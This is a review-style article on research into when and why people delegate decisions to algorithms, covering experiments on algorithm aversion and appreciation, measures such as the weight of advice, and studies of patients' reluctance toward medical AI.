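# Which decisions people will delegate to algorithms, and why

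## What delegating a decision means and how willingness is measured

Delegating a decision means letting another person or a system make it. People have long delegated decisions to doctors, brokers and judges, and now they delegate to algorithms too. An algorithm is any computer procedure that produces a judgement or a decision, whether it is a formula that adds a few weighted numbers or a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. People readily accept algorithms for some decisions and refuse them for others, sometimes even when they know the algorithm is more accurate. Psychologists, economists and legal scholars have studied this pattern mostly through experiments and surveys, and their results depend a good deal on exactly what they asked.

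### The dispute over clinical and statistical prediction

The question of which decisions people will delegate to algorithms grew out of an older argument about whether experts or statistical rules predict better. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of statistical rules, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the rules did better. Robyn Dawes later gathered evidence that even simple linear models, which add up weighted facts about a case, beat experts at clinical diagnosis and at forecasting graduate students' success. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. As Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) recount in *Algorithm Aversion*, the rules outperformed the experts by 10% on average, and rules beat experts far more often than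 experts beat rules. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, attribute much of the advantage to consistency. A rule reduces the effects of bias and of noise (chance variation in how people judge similar cases), and it avoids errors such as miscalculation and poor recall.

Experts were slow to accept this. Meehl described the scepticism of clinicians who heard the findings, and other researchers reported similar reactions. They gave many reasons for the resistance, including that a rule cannot take account of the individual case, cannot learn, and dehumanises the people it judges. Most of this writing relied on anecdotes. According to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), decades passed before anyone tested the supposed mistrust, and the results were mixed. People who imagined themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation of an operation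 more often than a computer's. But people working on logic problems agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system" than when the same argument came from a human.

This report addresses three questions: which decisions people will let an algorithm make, why they accept it for those decisions and refuse it for others, and whether their willingness varies with the stakes and reversibility of the decision. Stakes are how much is lost if the decision is wrong. Reversibility is how fully people can notice and undo a wrong decision, and how much effort or money that takes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats the two as separate properties of a task. Sending an email, unlike drafting one, is irreversible whatever the email is about. The framework also lists verifiability, which is how hard and expensive it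 is to check the outcome. Verifiability affects reversibility too, because people have to notice a mistake before they can undo it. The third question is a puzzle because a person who cared only about expected losses would choose the more accurate option at any stakes.

### Four arrangements

Studies differ in who holds the final say, and a result from one arrangement need not hold in another. An investor and a program that picks shares can illustrate all four:

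- Taking advice: the program recommends a purchase, and the investor decides.
- Delegation with human review: the program decides, and a person checks its output with the power to change or stop it.
- Full delegation: the program decides and buys, and nobody checks before the money moves.
- Being the subject of a delegated decision: a pension fund hands the choice to the program, and the member whose savings are at risk had no part in that step.

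A line or two of wording can determine whether a scenario describes full delegation or advice. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) gave participants an investment scenario. Some read that "the decision is made for you" and that the money would leave their account automatically, which is full delegation. Others read that "you have final say over the decision" and that they could refuse the transfer, which is advice. If a study doesn't specify who has the final say, participants have to guess, and two people who give the same answer may have agreed to different things.

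A person who asks an algorithm for advice can still ignore a bad recommendation, but full delegation removes that protection. It also tends to cover more than a single judgement, since a system that takes over an entire task may plan and carry out actions on the user's behalf (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). Much ordinary use falls between advice and full delegation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) asked participants separately about consulting an AI system, letting it draft something and letting it act for them. Drafting resembles advice because the user approves the text, but the paper cites evidence that suggestions shape what people write and the opinions they express even when they keep final approval.

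Human review protects people only if the reviewer checks the algorithm's recommendations. Automation bias, the habit of following automated recommendations without enough checking, even when they are wrong, can make review ineffective. A reviewer who approves everything has in practice delegated the decision fully, despite still being formally in charge.

People affected by a delegated decision did not choose the algorithm, and they may gain nothing from the time or money it saves. Bambauer and Risch (2022), in *Worse Than Human?*, asked people from this position whether they would rather have a human or an algorithm determine an outcome that affected their own welfare. Preferences do not always depend on whether people are making the decision or are affected by it. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, by Filiz, Judek and colleagues, reports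 that Utz, Wolfers and Göritz varied this and found a significant difference in only one of three scenarios, the allocation of ventilators to Covid-19 patients.

### Aversion in the strict and the loose sense

Algorithm aversion, loosely defined, is a preference for a human over an algorithm. A stricter definition also requires that the person know the algorithm performs better. Researchers use both definitions, often without saying which, and a result can count as aversion under the loose definition but not the strict one.

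Filiz and colleagues used the strict definition in an experiment with 143 students at Ostfalia University in Germany in November 2020. Each student played a businessperson choosing whether a specialised algorithm or a human expert would carry out a service. The students read in the instructions that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the expert 60%. They earned €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the expert lowered their expected payment from €2.80 to €2.40. Fifty-six students (39%) chose the expert, which is aversion in the strict sense. The other 61% chose the algorithm, so a reader who looked only at the majority could report the same experiment as evidence that people prefer algorithms.

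*On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) provides the opposite case. Nationally representative samples in six countries chose between human and algorithmic decision-makers in ten scenarios, most of them involving serious risks. In the baseline condition, which gave participants no further information about either option, strong majorities in every country preferred the human. These answers show aversion in the loose sense, but they cannot show strict aversion, because nobody had told the participants which option was more accurate. Someone who picks the human because they believe the human is better is acting sensibly on that belief, even if it is false. The distinction matters in practice because evidence of accuracy may correct a false belief but, by definition, does not remove strict aversion.

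Some definitions fall between these two. Sunstein and Gaffe separate cases where algorithms generally outperform people, cases where people outperform algorithms, and cases where nobody knows which is better. They regard aversion as an apparent mistake only where the algorithm is better, but their test does not consider what the chooser knows. A patient who turns down a superior diagnostic program without having heard of its record would count as averse by their test but not by that of Filiz and colleagues. *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making* (Burton, Stein and Jensen, 2020), which covers 61 articles published between 1950 and 2018, describes aversion as the reluctance of human forecasters to use "superior but imperfect algorithms". The main finding of Dietvorst and colleagues concerned people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes, but later authors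 have cited it as proof of a general distrust.

Logg and colleagues use the term "algorithm appreciation" for giving more weight to advice when it comes from an algorithm than when the same advice comes from a person. The same person can show both appreciation and aversion, although the terms sound like opposites. Someone may give more weight to a program's advice than to a colleague's and still refuse to let the program decide.

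### Choices, ratings and the weight of advice

The most direct measure of willingness is a choice between a human and an algorithm. In a scenario experiment, people judge a described case, and their answer has no real consequences. In an incentivised experiment, the choice affects real money or some other real outcome, as when participants decide whether their own forecasts or a model's will determine their bonus. A yes-or-no choice does not show how strong the preference is. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, in *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, measure its strength by varying how much people earn for ceding control to the algorithm. The extra payment a participant needs before handing over control shows how reluctant they are.

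Ratings of trust or comfort are easier to collect, and surveys rely on them heavily, but they measure attitudes, which may not predict behavior. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice does not predict…*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) studied people forecasting geopolitical events, who said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. The source of the advice made no difference to how much they revised their forecasts. They responded mainly to how close the advice was to what they already believed and how confident the adviser was. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) finds that most studies of generative AI also examine intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and that few observe people relying on a system for a decision with consequences.

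The weight of advice records what people do with a recommendation. A participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate. The measure is the share of the distance that the participant moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the first estimate is 100, the advice is 140 and the final estimate is 120. The participant moved 20 of the 40 points between the first estimate and the advice, so the weight is 0.5. Staying at 100 gives 0, and adopting 140 gives 1. A final estimate of 150 would give 1.25. Logg and colleagues, following earlier practice, reset values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. If the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

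A person who gets advice from one randomly selected individual usually does best to average the two estimates, which is a weight of 0.5. People move only about 30 to 35% of the way towards the advice. They underweight nearly all advice, so a participant who prefers their own judgement to a model's may distrust the model or may simply be overconfident. To separate these explanations, Logg and colleagues gave everyone identical advice and changed only the label, telling some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Because the participant always makes the final decision, the weight of advice measures advice-taking and cannot show whether anyone would delegate.

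Studies that measure choices and studies that measure weight of advice have produced contradictory findings. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets (2025) examined one such contradiction. In earlier studies where people forecast from a set of cues about each case, they preferred algorithms until they received feedback on outcomes, and preferred human forecasts afterwards. Studies of time series, where people extend a line of past values, had found the reverse. The cue studies had measured choices, while the time-series studies had measured weight of advice. When Harvey and De Baets gave participants the time-series task as a choice, the disagreement about feedback disappeared.

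Every measure also reflects what participants imagine an algorithm to be. Logg and colleagues asked 226 people, some of them MBA students, to define the word. Of their answers, 42% described mathematics, an equation or a calculation, and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure. Someone asked in 2026 may well think of a chatbot, in which case older results describe attitudes to something different.

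### Effect sizes and side-by-side comparison

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers convert results into an effect size. The most common is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In one task by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from people, with a spread of about 0.36 in each group. Dividing the difference of 0.15 by 0.36 gives a d of 0.42. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random member of the algorithm group would score higher than a random member of the human group only about 62 times in 100.

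A negative d means that people prefer the human. Schaap and Bosse had 211 British participants mark their choice on a scale from 1 (definitely the human expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The average was 3.75 against a midpoint of 4, and the spread was 2.34, which gives a d of −0.11. This preference for the human is too small to distinguish from chance.

The photograph task had a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees only one version and the researcher compares groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant responds to every version. This removes differences between people from the comparison and requires fewer participants, but participants can see what the researcher is varying and may adjust their answers to look consistent or fair.

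Researchers also choose whether participants judge the human and the algorithm separately or side by side. Many qualities are hard to assess alone. A patient told only that a program reads scans with 90% accuracy has little idea whether that is good, and may rate it as acceptable. If the patient also learns that a doctor is 80% accurate, the program's advantage is clear. If the comparison is with a doctor whose accuracy isn't given, the patient may notice mainly that one of the two is a person. Side-by-side comparison can therefore raise or lower the algorithm's rating, depending on which difference it highlights. Schaap and Bosse complain that earlier studies often gave unequal information about the two options, which favoured the human.

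The two formats can give the same result. Logg and colleagues ran both with 154 participants at an American university, again using the photograph. Participants who saw only one adviser gave the advice more weight when it came from the algorithm, and 39 of the 52 who could choose their adviser picked the algorithm. The task was a low-stakes guess with a checkable answer, so the result may not carry over to a diagnosis or a prison sentence. A study can also combine the two formats. Filiz and colleagues gave each student one of six contexts, such as reading MRI scans or selecting recipes, and asked them to choose between the algorithm and the expert. Only the comparison between contexts is between-subjects.

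## Experiments on forecasts and advice

The most widely cited explanations of why people accept or refuse algorithms come from experiments with a simple task. A participant and a statistical model each estimate the same number, such as a student's exam rank. The researchers then observe whether the participant chooses to use the model's estimate instead of their own, or how far they adjust their own estimate towards the model's when it is given as advice. Because the researchers know the true number, they can tell when refusing the model costs the participant money.

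### Seeing a model make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies of this kind with 2,367 participants. Some came to a university laboratory, and others took part through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. In three of the studies, participants played a business school admissions officer. They saw eight facts about each of the real past applicants they were shown and predicted how well each one had done. In the other two, participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. The algorithm was a statistical model that used the same facts.

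Participants chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. Before choosing, some saw the model's forecasts and the true results, some made their own forecasts and saw the results, some saw both sets of results, and a control group saw neither. The choice was full delegation on a small scale, and in the admissions task it covered all ten paid forecasts at once.

In all four studies that varied whether people saw the model perform, those who had seen it chose it less often. Seeing the human perform did not significantly reduce how often participants chose the human, even though people's average errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90 to 97% larger in the airline task. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of results, 610 (83%) saw the model outperform the human. Even these participants chose the model less often than those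 who had never seen it perform, though in one of the four studies the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Some of the lost confidence was a reasonable correction. In the largest study, with 1,036 participants, the control group expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. Those who had watched the model expected about 15. Participants who had seen their own results also expected less of themselves, 8 states rather than 17, but this did not lead more of them to choose the model. Those who saw both sets of results still expected the model to get nearly twice as many states right as they would. Among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to be perfect, most still chose it after seeing it perform (55%, compared with 63% of those who had not seen it).

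Participants who had equal confidence in the two forecasters mostly bet on the human. Later work by Berkeley Dietvorst suggests that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether an algorithm meets some target, when they should ask whether it beats the human. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, participants in one of these studies who believed that an algorithm would outperform them still kept their own forecasts after learning that it usually fell short of their performance goal. Beliefs about learning may also contribute, since participants in the 2015 studies rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who thinks this way could expect a person to learn from an error that a formula would keep repeating.

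### The same advice with a different label

The task in the photograph experiment described above had an obvious numerical answer, but Logg and colleagues found that people also gave more weight to advice from an algorithm in tasks that seem less suited to a formula. They asked 215 people to forecast the positions of ten songs on the next Billboard chart. Participants moved 37% of the way towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 21% when they thought it came from 275 other people. Another 286 people predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable a stranger would find a possible date. They moved 38% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 26% when they thought it came from other people. In both experiments the advice was an average of many people's estimates, so the researchers could truthfully describe it either way.

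Logg and colleagues showed the matchmaking materials to 119 researchers and offered a prize for accurate predictions of the results. They recruited the researchers through personal requests and the mailing list of a learned society for the study of judgement. On average, the researchers wrongly predicted that participants would give the human advice more weight.

The preference for algorithmic advice was weaker among people who were less comfortable with numbers, but it did not vary with age. Logg and colleagues also gave four forecasting questions to 70 people who worked in US national security and to 301 online participants. One question asked whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to the human advice, while the professionals gave little weight to either and showed almost no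 preference between them. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, the professionals' final forecasts were less accurate than those of the online participants. Because the professionals resisted advice in general, the result is weak evidence that experts dislike algorithms in particular.

People can also prefer an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 participants, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's advice was based on the estimates of 314 people. Participants would have been most accurate if they had moved their estimates halfway towards the person's advice and all the way to the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's advice and 34% towards the algorithm's, so they fell further short with the algorithm.

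### Why the 2015 and 2019 results are compatible

The participants in Logg and colleagues' 2019 advice experiments had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion mainly among people who had, and their control groups either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. Four of their five studies also compared the model with the participant's own forecast, whereas Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with other people.

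Logg and colleagues tested whether people choose an algorithm less often when the alternative is their own estimate rather than someone else's. They gave 403 people the airline task from the 2015 studies, without information about past performance, and let them choose whose estimate would set their bonus. Of those choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups, but people were more confident in their own estimate than in a stranger's. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms is therefore overconfidence in one's own judgment. Similarly, in one of the 2015 studies, participants who earned money for landing within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the usual 5, were more confident in their own estimates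 and chose the model less often, although their confidence in the model had not changed.

Dietvorst and colleagues also had 354 people choose between the model's forecasts and another person's. Those who had seen the model perform still chose it less often, so overconfidence cannot explain everything. The contrast between taking advice and delegating does not account for the disagreement either, since the 66% and 88% in the airline task are choices to delegate. Together, the experiments suggest that most people will use an algorithm for a forecast when they know nothing about its record, that fewer will when it would replace their own judgement, and that seeing its errors lowers the share further.

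### A small right to change the forecast

People who reject a model because they know it will sometimes be wrong might accept it if they could correct it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. In a laboratory, 288 participants predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a mathematics test. All of them read that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among those who had to use either the model's forecasts unchanged or their own, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule it completely, but for only 10 of the 20 students.

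In a second study, with 816 online participants, people were more likely to choose a model if they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered. The model was chosen by 47% of those who could not change its forecasts, 71% of those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. Under the limit of 2, those who chose the model moved its forecasts by an average of only 1.33 percentiles. Participants who could make adjustments had smaller errors and earned more, mainly because more of them relied on the model. Other research has found that people's adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse.

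A third study, with 818 participants, examined what happens after people have used a model and seen its errors. Compared with participants who had to accept the model's forecasts, those who could modify them were more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe that the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose an algorithm for the next round. So a little control can offset some of the confidence people lose in a model when they see its errors.

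When people can move a model's forecast by only 2 points on a 100-point scale, the model almost entirely determines the outcome. In the terms used earlier, this is formally human review but close to full delegation, and people accepted it about as readily as an arrangement that let them move the forecast by 10 points. One group in the first study saw each of the model's forecasts before giving their own and could use it however they liked. They still stayed close to what they had seen, differing from the model by an average of 8 percentiles. The difference was 19 percentiles among people who had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own and had not seen the model's.

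People want control over human forecasts as well as algorithmic ones. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were also more willing to use another participant's forecasts when they could modify them. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen ran three experiments on investing and dating, with 841 participants in total. Participants compared human and algorithmic decision-makers that varied in how much control they left the user and how good their results were. Both factors affected the choice, but their relative importance differed between investing and dating. The researchers found little sign that people reject algorithms by default. Someone who won't let a program invest their savings may be just as unwilling to let a human broker do it.

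### Objective and subjective tasks

The same person might trust a program with directions but refuse its advice on whom to marry. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) argues that this trust depends on how objective a task seems. People credit algorithms with logic but not with intuition or emotion, so they expect algorithms to do well at tasks that depend on measurable facts and badly at tasks that depend on opinion or feeling. The argument rests on six experiments with more than 56,000 participants, most of whom saw online advertisements.

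In the advertising experiment, people saw an advertisement for financial or dating advice from either a human or an algorithm. For financial advice, the click rates were nearly equal, at 1.8% for the human and 1.6% for the algorithm. For dating advice, they were 2.1% and 0.5%. The experiment has an advantage over asking for opinions because people made a real choice without knowing that researchers were comparing their responses. But clicking on an advertisement shows interest in advice without committing the person to follow it.

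The result seems to conflict with the matchmaking experiment by Logg and colleagues, where people gave more weight to an algorithm in a judgment about romance, but the two tasks differed. The matchmakers predicted a stranger's tastes, received a specific number, and compared it with an average from other ordinary people. The people who saw the advertisements were considering advice about their own lives, and the alternative was a human adviser. A task can feel more subjective when it concerns one's own life. A related explanation from research on medical decisions is uniqueness neglect, the worry that an algorithm will overlook what is particular to the patient.

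How objective a task seems depends partly on how it is described. According to Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, a summary of the same research, people clicked more often on an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice when it presented dating as benefiting from quantitative data. In a study of stock index forecasts, Castelo and colleagues told some participants that share prices depend on numerical indicators and others that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 with the numerical description and 0.22 with the emotional one. The difference disappeared when participants first read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions, with reliance at 0.36 to 0.40 under both descriptions.

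The belief behind this effect may well have weakened since 2019, when participants needed to be told that computers could write music or recognise a mood. Many people in 2026 have used a chatbot that does such things. However, Castelo and colleagues found that evidence of an algorithm's superior performance persuades people less when the task seems subjective, perhaps because they doubt that anyone can measure success at it.

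### Uncertainty and the hope of a perfect answer

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) offers an explanation based on risk. Its nine studies, with 4,820 participants, found that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. The difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one therefore feels larger than the difference between a bad forecast and a very bad one.

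This can favour a worse forecaster. Suppose that the displeasure an error causes equals the square root of the error. A model that always misses by 16 points causes a displeasure of 4. A person who is exactly right half the time and misses by 36 points the other half has a larger average error, 18 points, but causes an average displeasure of only 3. Someone with these preferences will choose the person despite knowing that the model is more accurate on average.

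In a predictable domain, the algorithm is often nearly perfect, so a human has no better chance of giving an excellent answer. In an unpredictable domain, even the best possible algorithm regularly misses by a moderate amount. Human judgement varies more, which makes it attractive as a gamble. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* therefore presents the finding as a willingness to take risks for exceptional accuracy, rather than an aversion to algorithms as such. If that is right, better algorithms will not remove people's reluctance to use them in areas where chance plays a large part, because no algorithm there can come close to perfection.

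Evidence from 2015 limits this explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues considered whether people choose humans in the hope of perfection, but participants in their airline task thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect prediction. Seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it. The airline task was fairly predictable, however, with a correlation of 0.92 between the model's forecasts and the outcomes. The correlation was only 0.53 in the admissions task, which is closer to the conditions that Dietvorst and Bharti describe, but the researchers did not ask about perfect predictions there. A hope of perfection may therefore matter in uncertain domains without explaining aversion to algorithms in predictable ones.

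### Beliefs about ability and dislike of algorithms

Seen errors and perceived subjectivity both work by changing what people believe an algorithm can do. Someone might also simply dislike using one, whatever its ability. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, proposes a way to separate the two, which she adapts from economic research on gender discrimination. In her model an evaluator judges a piece of work from a signal of its quality and from a prior belief about the group that produced it, human or algorithm:

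expected quality = w × signal + (1 − w) × prior belief about the group

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the signal becomes more precise. The evaluator approves the work if its expected quality is at least c, which represents distaste for the group. Suppose an answer gives a signal of 6, and the evaluator's prior belief is 6 for economists and 4 for chatbots. If w is 0.5, the expected quality is 6 for an economist's answer and 5 for a chatbot's. If w is 0.9, the figures are 6 and 5.8. More precise information shrinks the gap that comes from beliefs but does not change c. Aversion must therefore come from beliefs if it disappears when quality is easy to judge, while any that remains points to dislike.

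Antoniou then ran an online experiment in which participants judged whether five answers to economic questions, some objective and some subjective, were correct. Participants read that the answers came either from human economists or from AI chatbots. They did not systematically favour the answers attributed to humans, so the experiment could not show whether aversion comes from beliefs about ability or from dislike. The two could have cancelled out if participants disliked chatbots but thought them more able, though Antoniou found no sign of this. Judging an answer also demands less than acting on it, and someone might accept that a chatbot is right about inflation without letting it manage their pension.

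*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment on how people revise their beliefs about AI. The 240 participants worked with a simulated AI system on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted the system's answers in advance so that its accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. On each trial, participants either accepted the system's output or acted independently. The researchers compared participants' changing estimates of the system's accuracy with Bayes' rule, the formula for how much new evidence should change a belief.

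Participants revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as the rule requires. Suppose a user believes a system is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it succeed in 8 of 10 attempts. After one failure, the rule lowers the estimate to 8 in 11, or about 73%, but a user who updates half as much would still say 76%. Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. When their final estimate in one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate in the next was 3 to 4 points higher, even though the system's accuracy differed between the tasks. A user who sees a system correct grammar well could therefore come to rely on its travel plans.

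Participants in the 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues abandoned a model after seeing a few errors, which seems inconsistent with slow updating, but their beliefs about the model did not collapse. After watching ten forecasts, they still expected it to be exactly right far more often than it was. Their choices changed more than their stated beliefs would justify, so something like the distaste Antoniou describes may also have influenced them. In the 2026 experiment, beliefs about accuracy were the main influence on whether people accepted the system's answers. The paper is inconsistent about self-confidence. According to its abstract, confidence separately reduced reliance, but according to its introduction, confidence had no such effect once beliefs were taken into account.

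### Small bets and consequential decisions

The sums in these experiments were small. In the first admissions study, choosing one's own forecasts over the model's cost an average of 40 cents. Participants also had only accuracy to consider, since they didn't have to justify their choice to a patient or a defendant, or live with harm to someone else. It is hard to infer from such tasks whether people would behave the same way with a great deal to lose, and none of these experiments tested whether people choose differently when they can undo a mistake. Castelo and colleagues report that people trusted algorithms less for more consequential tasks, but diagnosing a disease differs from recommending a film in many ways besides the stakes.

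The participants were mostly students and online workers, but professionals make many important decisions. The national security sample suggests that professionals can respond differently. So does a 2009 survey, cited by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms when making clinical predictions.

Participants in the 2015 studies also got feedback that is often missing from real decisions. They learned the truth seconds after each forecast and could compare the model's errors with their own. A doctor may wait years to learn whether a prognosis was right, and an employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be more willing to use algorithms when they can't see the errors or the algorithm itself, as is often the case for patients in a doctor's office. People could therefore stay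 confident in an algorithm that makes important decisions because they don't see its mistakes.

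## Scenario experiments on medical decisions

Patients seldom see a diagnostic program make a mistake, so seeing mistakes cannot explain much of their reluctance to use one. Many prefer a doctor even when all they know about the program is that it is just as accurate. Researchers study this reluctance mainly with scenario experiments about care such as a skin check or an operation.

### The preference for a doctor at equal accuracy

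*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reported a widely cited series of such experiments. In the first, participants could enrol for a free stress diagnosis, and all read the same figures on its accuracy. According to *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (2026), 40% enrolled when a clinician would make the diagnosis and 26% when a computer would. In the second, participants were willing to pay more to switch from an AI provider to an equally good human one than to switch the other way.

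The third study had three versions, covering skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker implantation. Participants compared two providers. The first was always human, while the second was human for some participants and a computer for the rest. The second provider's record was equal to the first's, slightly better or much better. Participants favoured a better provider of either kind, but less strongly when it was a computer. Longoni and colleagues concluded that people resisted medical AI even when it outperformed a human.

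*Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) disputed that conclusion using the same data. Participants had answered on a 7-point scale on which 4 meant indifference. When the computer had the better record, the average answer ranged from 4.64 to 5.97 and was reliably above 4 in all six comparisons. The effect of accuracy was two to three times as large as the effect of the provider being a computer. On average, then, participants preferred a better machine to a worse doctor, which is not aversion in the strict sense, although they preferred a better doctor to a worse doctor by a wider margin.

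The original researchers replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2020) that they had never claimed patients always refuse AI. They described the type of provider as one consideration that patients weigh against accuracy and price. Their fourth study had measured this trade-off by having participants choose repeatedly among three providers that differed in type, accuracy (81, 84 or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). The estimates from these choices showed that the type of provider mattered most, with accuracy close behind and price a distant third. But that ranking depends on the range of values tested. Accuracy varied by only 6 percentage points, and it would have mattered more if the range had been wider.

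Participants also differed widely in the value they placed on a provider being automated, with an average of −29.8 and a standard deviation of 52.2. If individual values followed a bell curve, about 28% of participants would have preferred the automated provider at the same accuracy and price. In a further note, Pezzo and Beckstead warned that other writers might cite the 2019 experiments to prove that accuracy does not matter to patients, when the data clearly show that it does.

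### Uniqueness neglect

Longoni and colleagues attribute the preference for a doctor to uniqueness neglect, which is patients' expectation that a machine will treat them as an average case. In their fifth study, people who saw themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more. In the sixth, participants' worry about being treated this way statistically accounted for their preference.

The last three studies tested conditions that might remove the preference. It disappeared when the AI provider offered care described as personalised, when participants chose for someone else, and when the AI only supported a physician who made the final decision. The personalised care condition tests the explanation most directly, though participants may also have taken "personalised" to mean better. The other two conditions changed more than the chance of being overlooked. A physician who makes the final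 decision can catch errors and answer for them, and people who choose for someone else do not bear the consequences of a mistake themselves.

Uniqueness neglect is a belief about accuracy, which makes strict aversion harder to identify in medicine. Suppose a patient reads that a program is right 90% of the time and a doctor 85%. A patient who thinks their own case is unusual may accept both figures as averages but expect the program to be right only 80% of the time for them, and so choose the doctor. *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* (2023) reports a similar pattern for AI systems that rate people's moral character. People underestimated how common their own moral profile was and expected AI to be less accurate for unusual profiles, so they expected it to misjudge them. If patients reason this way, part of their mistake is about how unusual they are, and better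 average results will do little to correct it.

Attempts to confirm the explanation have had mixed results. *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare* (2021) surveyed two representative European samples during the Covid-19 pandemic. About one person in ten would have used an AI physician instead of a human one. The belief that human physicians overlook patients' particular characteristics predicted this choice, but the fear that AI would overlook them did not. Patients who already find their care impersonal may therefore think they have less to lose with AI. In Chinese experiments, *Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?* (2022) found that worry about untailored care contributed to resistance, but so did concerns about privacy.

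A large German experiment raises doubts about how researchers measure uniqueness neglect, the belief that AI overlooks what is distinctive about each patient. For *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) gave 3,030 people descriptions of a hospital AI system between December 2023 and February 2024. The descriptions varied in how often the system made mistakes, whether it decided alone, what it cost, and whether doctors could trace and monitor its decisions. On a 7-point scale, participants' expectation of a personalised diagnosis fell by 0.35 points when the AI decided alone. It fell by 0.74 points when the AI made more mistakes than doctors, although a system can make mistakes and still tailor its care. Ratings of support and safety followed the same pattern. People seem to have formed one general impression of each system and based all their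 answers on it. If so, a questionnaire that finds a link between uniqueness neglect and refusal may be measuring a general dislike of the system in both cases.

Emotion may also help explain aversion to medical AI. *Feeling powerful and less emotional* (2026) reports that participants who were given a sense of power, for instance by playing a powerful role, were less averse to medical AI, and attributes this to weaker reliance on emotion. The role-play gave them no reason to think that the AI would give more weight to their individual characteristics.

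### The illusion of understanding a doctor

Patients also describe algorithms as opaque, although few could explain how a doctor reaches a diagnosis. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) tested whether people overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions. The research consisted of five experiments with 2,699 participants, followed by a field study using online advertisements.

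In the first experiment, participants rated how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm examines skin scans for cancer. They then explained the process step by step and rated their understanding again. On a 7-point scale, their understanding of the doctor fell from 5.08 to 4.52, while their understanding of the algorithm fell only from 3.99 to 3.83 (Cadario, 2020, poster). Participants had therefore overestimated their understanding of the doctor more than that of the algorithm, though they still felt that they understood the doctor better.

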